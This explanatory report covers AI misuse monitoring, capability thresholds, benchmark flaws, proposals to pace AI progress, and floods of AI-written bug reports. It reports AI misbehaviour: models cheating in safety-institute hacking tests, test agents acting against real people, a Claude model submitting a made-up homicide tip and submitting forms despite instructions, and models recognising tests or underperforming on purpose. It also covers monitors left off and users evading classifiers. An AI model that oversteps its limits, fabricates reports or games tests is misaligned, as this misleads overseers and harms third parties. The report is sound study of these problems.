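Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much the number of reported cases depends on the detection tools used. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that receives them, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 cases, software matched a file's digital fingerprint to that of a known image. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises images nobody has catalogued. Without that classifier, the total could have been 13 per cent lower for the same uploads.

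A fall in bans is also hard to interpret, because harmful users may have given up, moved to another company or learned to hide. Companies could make the ban totals more useful by estimating how many separate operators were behind the accounts and how long each had been active. They could also review a large random sample of conversations every month using the same method, so that the results would not rise just because investigators had worked harder.

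### Anthropic's eleven months without filters

All these methods fail if the monitors are off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on conversations with the contractors who help train its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers could not stop dangerous requests or record them for review.

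Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop a person who wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave.

To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

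This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teamers, because posing as one would have been the best cover for a real attacker. Staff read only 30 of about 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if 35 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about one time in 20. A few people could have read the other 348 in a few days.

The discovery changed a published safety judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. At the time Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it revised that February rating to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the new document, specifies that this change concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons. (Anthropic also raised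 its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, for different reasons.)

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap led to real harm. The revision still makes sense, because if one monitor could be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, others could be too. The company now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if somebody claimed to have got round the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover.

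An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models for things outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had taken model weights or customer data, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. Almost all the delay came before the tip, so a faster response would have made little difference.

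### Several providers, and models that leave no logs

Harmful users can also hide part of their work from a company by splitting it between providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for profile pictures. After Anthropic's bans in May, the developer of the chikungunya platform changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic's classifiers would then have recorded fewer refusals, even though customers were asking the same questions.

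Models with downloadable weights make detection harder still. Anyone with suitable computers can run one privately, so the developer has no prompts or logs to check and no account to ban. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 this way to investigate its break-in, and a criminal can do the same. The September report describes a China-based user who had Claude help write software for planning attacks on air defences, including targets in Taiwan, while running another model on an internal network. Anthropic learned about the private model only because the user connected it to software that Claude was helping to build. Someone who used only the private model would not have appeared in the report.

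If stricter monitoring drives harmful users to downloadable models, a company's ban count may fall while the harm continues elsewhere. The remaining signals then come later and from other sources, such as a victim's security logs, a supplier's record of a suspicious order or a police investigation. A cloud company that rents out the computers may know who the customer is and how much computing they use, but that reveals little about what they asked the model.

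### Who passes a warning to whom

Companies exchange information because each sees only part of such operations. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told the other AI developers how the studio had used their models, and gave Apple and Google details of the publishers behind the apps. It passed findings about weapons work to public bodies and other companies, and indicators from several propaganda campaigns to industry and research partners. It also contributed some results on hacking to Verizon's annual data breach report, according to its study of the 832 accounts.

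Internet addresses, website names and file names are easy to share and the recipient can search for them immediately, but they go out of date quickly. The Russian spies in the September report had AI agents that rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it, so a description of one version might not match the next. A description of how a group behaves lasts longer, but writing one may require details from private conversations. Companies are understandably cautious about sharing those details with a competitor, especially when the suspicion might be wrong.

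A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. Another provider may consider research like the chikungunya project legitimate because it could also help produce a vaccine. A sender who chooses the recipients may also leave out a small AI company or an unsuspecting victim.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose more permanent arrangements. They want insurers to pool data on AI incidents, and NIST to run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's collection of aviation safety reports. They also recommend an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those through which banks and power companies already warn one another about attacks. They think this depends on a long-term reauthorisation for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

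Such a centre could start with just three members. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments of the large models on which other companies build their products. If those three joined and one banned a user, the other two could watch for that user. The centre would still need reports from victims and cloud companies to learn about models that people run on their own computers.

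## Detecting jumps in capability

Misuse monitoring starts once people are using a model. Testing can give an earlier warning, because a developer can measure a model's capabilities before anyone outside the company has access to it.

The developer defines a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It then chooses tasks that stand in for that ability and sets a threshold, the score at which it will act. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on what users may ask, tighter protection for the model's weights or a delay to the release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use.

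A threshold offers little protection if the developer is free to ignore it. According to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's criticisms and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed precautions the company had taken, including delaying its Mythos model.

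### The margin between threshold and danger

A threshold has to be lower than the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, because models keep improving between tests and while the developer installs safeguards. Suppose a company scores hacking ability on a scale of 0 to 100, and experts think the danger begins at 60. Its models gain 3 points a month, it tests them every four months, and the safeguards take two months to install. A model that scores just below the threshold on one test could gain 12 points before the next test and 6 more while the safeguards are installed, so the threshold should be no higher than 42.

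In the worst case, a model scores just under the threshold and the company does nothing. Four months later the next test shows a score 12 points higher, and the model gains another 6 points before the safeguards are ready. The margin must therefore be at least 18 points, which puts the threshold at 42. In general,

margin > r × (T + S) + e

where r is the rate of progress, T the time between tests, S the time needed for safeguards and e the amount by which a test may understate the ability. If the test can be 5 points too low, the threshold drops to 37.

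Now suppose that progress doubles to 6 points a month and the threshold stays at 42. A model that scored 41 would pass 60 in a little over three months, before the next test. The company could lower its threshold to 24, but it would then need expensive safeguards for much weaker models. Alternatively, it could test every three months, which would bring the margin back to 18 points.

Security problems can lengthen the interval between tests. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but developers kept working during it, and Anthropic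 released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI also paused testing that month, but it paused training too, so its most capable models were not improving untested.

The formula also assumes steady progress. If one new model scores 25 points higher than the last, even a well-chosen margin can disappear between two tests. Developers can reduce this risk by testing unfinished versions during training, so that they see a large jump as several smaller steps.

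### Saturated tests and leaked answers

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. Humans could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A developer that tested twice a year could have seen scores rise from near zero to about 70 per cent between one test and the next.

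Tests are least informative at the two ends of their range. When every model scores close to zero, a test barely distinguishes a model that is far from succeeding from one that is about to succeed. At the top, a test becomes saturated, and better models can no longer score noticeably higher. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 per cent. Anyone tracking only MMLU would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

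Scores also depend on the set-up, which includes the instructions, tools and software used with the model during a test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. If a safeguard applied at 80 per cent, only the test with the adapted set-up would have triggered it.

When a model scores higher with software adapted to it than with a standard set-up, the higher score is usually the better guide to potential misuse, because an attacker can adapt the software too. A standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies. If a developer publishes only the lower score, defenders may be unprepared. If it changes its set-up between models, it can create an apparent jump in capability or hide a real one.

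The choice of tasks can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo test of robot control because it did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, although it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that another model might have come first if a couple more of the 42 tasks had required precision. Safety tests that average over many skills have the same weakness, because the average can hardly move even when one dangerous skill rises sharply.

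Another problem is leakage, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model may remember a solution instead of working it out. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems taken from real software projects, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

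These two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model could solve 40 per cent of a set of 100 problems without help, but has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58. If the grading software then rejects a fifth of its correct answers, the score falls to about 46. That is close to the true 40 only because the two errors happen to partly cancel, so a developer that repaired the grading without replacing the leaked problems would make the score less accurate.

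Keeping test questions private reduces leakage, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. A model can still break the rules during a private test, which can make it look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's hacking runs.

### Models that recognise a test

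UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Such evaluation awareness does not by itself prove that a model's behaviour changes.

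A model could deliberately do badly on a capability test to stay below the threshold. Developers can check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks. A sudden leap in its score, much larger than such brief training could produce, would suggest that the model already had the ability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

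### Measuring the trend across many tests

No single test lasts long enough to show a trend over several years, so researchers combine them. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that it puts models and tests on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. In its basic form, the expected score is

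score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and a how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent.

Suppose a is 1 and an older model scores 90 per cent on an easy test and 20 per cent on a hard one. Its capability is then 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard one's. A newer model that scores 50 per cent on the hard test is 1.4 units more capable than the older model, even if it never took the easy test. The equation also shows why saturated tests are poor at detecting jumps. One extra unit of capability raises a score of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a score of 99 per cent to only 99.6 per cent.

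Analysts can extend the past trend in a straight line and compare each new model with it. A single model far above the line would be a jump, and a run of models that climbs more steeply than the line would be a change of pace. Analysts should decide in advance how large a departure counts as a break, because with enough possible starting dates, almost any series will appear to change slope somewhere. CUSUM, the running total described earlier, could detect these breaks if each month's score were the distance from the line.

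For example, Anthropic drew a line through the scores of eight of its leading models on its own index, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a jump, but one model is not enough to tell whether the pace of improvement has changed. Outsiders can't easily check the calculation. *Epoch AI*, a companion guide, explains that Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

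A change of pace takes much longer to establish. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, at about 15 points a year, up from 8. But the index's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, a range of 7 points. At the faster pace, the best model would need a year to get 7 points above the old trend. Data from several models shorten the wait, but not by much if the models were scored on the same tests and therefore share the same errors.

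Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, including a combined mathematics score and METR's "time horizon", in case any one of them was faulty. Progress on METR's measure also accelerated, by 40 per cent starting in October 2024, but the two measures differ on when the acceleration began and how large it was.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR built the original version from three sets of tasks. One contained 66 single steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, and another contained research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, fitted a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and found the length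 at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line, so faster doubling appears as a steeper slope.

The uncertainty is now very large. Understanding AI reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress, so a model could be a year ahead of the trend and no one could prove it.

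The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough that such a model fails them. Longer tasks are expensive because they require paying experts for days of work. The problem has worsened as models have become stronger. According to the news site tokenfeed, METR said it could not reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview with its existing tasks.

METR has since tried a measure with no maximum score, which can keep rising as models improve. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve equal improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model was cheaper than a person only on small budgets. The measure has so far been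 tried on only one task, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

### How far forecasts fell behind

The safety margin depends on how fast people expect models to improve, and recent expectations have mostly been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with proven records at predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

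Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would reach only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. A company that had set a threshold at 50 per cent and relied on his forecast would have expected its models to finish the year well below it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Revenue is a poor measure of dangerous ability, but it affects exposure.

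Because most of these errors were in the same direction, averaging more forecasts would not have removed them. A developer could instead use past errors to choose the value of r in the margin formula. If earlier forecasts often predicted half the true pace, it should plan for at least twice the pace forecasters now expect. This rule would give too many warnings when progress is slow, and 18 months is a short record to base it on.

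Company leaders may have forecast better because they had already seen models that nobody else could use.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public tests cover released models, but a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June 2026 (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*). Outsiders learned of it from a leak around the end of March (Mowshowitz, *AI #162*). Anthropic then gave access only to selected cybersecurity organisations, because the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser (Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos*). In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

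Anyone who dated progress by public releases would have recorded this jump about four months late. The later release was better for safety because it gave defenders time to repair software. But organisations outside that group had less warning that such attacks were possible, and none before the leak.

Developers do reveal something about unreleased models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that OpenAI's published chart of training progress includes an internal model, which is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anonymous staff have also described strong internal models, as noted earlier. Outsiders can learn from these sources that internal models are ahead of released ones, but not which dangerous tasks they can perform.

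Government testers can learn more, but they may not be able to tell the public. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* reports that in June 2026 the US government told its testing body, CAISI, to stop publishing evaluations. Officials may still act on unpublished results, but hospitals and software companies cannot act on results they haven't seen.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. It examined training data, test results for internal models and forecasts of future ones to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, according to a German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's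 *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

More evaluators may soon work inside these companies. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators as part of new AI laws, as Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of them, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. (A later section considers outside review of developers' risk reports.)

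### The proposal to pace progress by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on any particular set of test tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that it has not seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

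Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

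Those modest gains came with very large changes in ability, and Pachocki expects more such changes at around 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. Perplexity is appealing as a warning mainly because capability tests can detect only the abilities someone thought to test. He also thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

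Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed a similar plan on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits that change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The criteria for passing the first limit would concern how well people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

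Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which then rewards the model for completing tasks, can make it much more capable without improving its predictions. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal index.

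| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's earlier trend, while log-perplexity barely changed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that log-perplexity tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A low figure is therefore a reason for concern, but a high one doesn't rule out a highly capable model.

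OpenAI's longer record supports this objection. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity figures despite coming almost three years apart. An alarm based on perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It would have done better in 2026, when the figures improved steeply.

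Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to game a limit. They could train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, in which faulty training tasks can teach a model to earn rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour give this concern some support. They fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which suggests that larger pretrained models behave better. But Kaplan acknowledges that growing evaluation awareness complicates the comparison, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could get round a limit by using the waiting time to find better training methods.

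Pachocki had already conceded several weaknesses in the measure, including that it doesn't count gains from step-by-step reasoning. Developers use different test texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Some text is impossible to predict perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest error a model can reach. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so a margin that looks safe on the chart could offer less and less protection.

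OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify the results. Mowshowitz adds that little text was held out for testing. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Limits on computing power are easier to define but have a related fault. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws assumed larger pretraining runs would produce the most advanced models, just as developers were turning to reasoning instead. Kaplan has now disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which is SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. If California counts operations the same way, the law's definition excludes most of those models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models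 exceeded the threshold.

Kaplan suggests combining several measures instead of relying on one limit: an index of finished models' abilities, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies and a delay before developers use a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay of this kind, with an exemption for safety work. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

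Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has settled how outsiders would check compliance. Reuters found that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the work begin. Anthropic mentioned an earlier decision to delay in its share prospectus, which is better evidence than a blog post because a false statement there carries legal risk. An embedded auditor, however, could check the training schedule directly.

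## False reports, floods of reports and deliberate manipulation

Few channels for reporting AI problems carry the legal risks of a share prospectus, and sending a mistaken or invented report takes almost no effort. Bad reports have used up the time of the people who sort them, lowered trust in everything else that arrives by the same channel, and pointed investigators at the wrong culprit. People with something to hide have also stopped true reports before they entered any channel.

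### The false homicide tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a made-up sighting to a website that the Philadelphia police run for public tips about unsolved murders. The model claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

Anthropic had told the model to think of example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A ban on submitting forms might not have stopped the model from doing so. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*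 describes another test in which Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view. Whether the model meant to deceive matters to whoever has to correct it, but a detective would have spent the same time looking for the person near that street either way.

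The police flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective or the unit that vets tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Officials have not explained why. The message had two obvious faults: the page described no suspect for anyone to match, and the sender asked for a reply but left the name and contact fields blank. Blank fields alone don't justify discarding a tip, because witnesses to a murder may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A filter strict enough to stop every machine-written message would also stop a tip from a frightened witness who had asked a chatbot for help with the wording.

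The tip was also a sign that an AI developer's tests were reaching real websites, but the police had no way to recognise this when they received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the testing process. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and published their own account before Anthropic's report of 9 October.

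Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new controls blocked all the reported cases, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, as it had in its earlier trials.

### Invented flaws in software

A single false tip did little damage. Software security offers much better evidence of what happens when AI-written reports arrive in bulk. Researchers who find a flaw in a program report it privately to its maintainers, who try to fix it before attackers find it. Many projects have paid a reward, called a bug bounty, for each confirmed flaw.

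Curl, a free tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one report in 20 had been any good before the closure. Chatbots had described functions that did not exist and called ordinary code dangerous. Someone still had to check each report, and Stenberg wrote that some took a long time to debunk. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but senders soon stopped admitting it.

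According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project concluded that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Suppose a report costs 50 cents to generate and one in 1,000 earns a $1,000 reward. Someone who submits 1,000 reports would pay $500 and receive $1,000. If maintainers need an hour to check each report, they would work 1,000 hours to learn of one flaw.

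Under the earlier formula for acting on a flag, a report with a 1-in-20 chance of being right is still worth reading if missing a real flaw would do more than 19 times as much harm as a wasted reading. For a widely used tool, it probably would. Curl's maintainers stopped paying for reports because they lacked the time to review them, although some were still useful. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

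Junk reports also led curl to warn that it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time. That may discourage fraudsters, but it also gives an honest researcher who is only 30 per cent sure of a finding a reason not to report it.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its bug bounty program, citing "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’* (2026). It kept other ways to report flaws open and promised an update in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (2026) adds that Intel has also suspended a bug bounty program, but has not confirmed that AI was the reason.

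A large company that turns away outside reports of flaws can partly replace them with reports from its own staff, but a project run by a few volunteers doesn't have the staff to do this. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in a July update of its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

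### Too many real flaws

Junk reports to curl largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the rate since March at about double that of 2025, with 15 to 16 per cent confirmed as vulnerabilities. That is more than six times as many real vulnerabilities as in the worst period. Reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities have also increased by roughly three-quarters, although more of them now identify an ordinary bug. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because the AI tools became much better that spring.

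By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg said his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time (quoted in Willison, *26th May 2026*, 2026). OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, was receiving about 70 messages a month in its security inbox, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

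Duplicates like these waste time, and they do not independently confirm that a flaw is real, since one tool may have made the same mistake many times. They still carry some information, because if a flaw is real and five strangers have found it with the same tool, an attacker with that tool can find it too.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, and it is finding them far faster than maintainers are fixing them. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed 90.6 per cent, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. But by early November, the project's public ledger listed 5,276 distinct flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 217. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports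 that Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since September and marked only 15 more as fixed. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Curl's experience with Glasswing was worse than the 90.6 per cent average suggests. A maintainer who relied on that average would have expected about three bad reports in 34, but 19 of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed were not vulnerabilities. He had confirmed six as low in severity. The figures are compatible because the security firms examined only findings rated serious, across more than 1,000 projects.

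Using AI to write patches does not yet clear the backlog of security reports. In August, researchers at 1Password found that about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. An incomplete patch that looks finished may be more dangerous than an open report, because nobody is still working on the flaw.

Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help assess and fix the flaws. Attackers can also read these reports. The maintainers are betting that this matters little for minor flaws, which made up over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years, and that they will get to the serious ones sooner.

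### The small share that attackers use

Publicly known software flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another count put the total at 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Some of the rise comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws to the records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

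VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws that attackers exploit is the number of flaws newly found to be exploited in a period, whatever their age, divided by the number published in that period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that this ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to about 1.4 per cent in 2026. VulnCheck calls the ratio steady, but this is true only within 2026. A defender who read every entry would now read about 71 for each exploited flaw, up from 37.

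Ignoring flaws found with AI is no safer than ignoring other flaws. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3 per cent. That share could still grow, because attacks often come months after a flaw is published.

A steady share is also less reassuring when the total is growing this fast. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and its total for the year had reached 1,363 by mid-November. If it counted the same way throughout, the monthly average more than doubled, from about 83 in the first half to about 193 after June. Garrity wrote in the summer that AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped relative to the evidence. The November total makes that harder to defend, unless VulnCheck got better at spotting attacks.

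When defenders decide which flaws to fix first, they look for published code that demonstrates an attack, because real attacks often follow within two days. This signal is also becoming less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written demonstrations are now common whenever a flaw attracts attention, and that many other supposed demonstrations contain no attack code.

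Offices that collect reports of AI incidents could be flooded in the same way. If California's portal filled with plausible complaints written by chatbots, officials short of time could lawfully leave the public's reports unread, including any warning from a victim.

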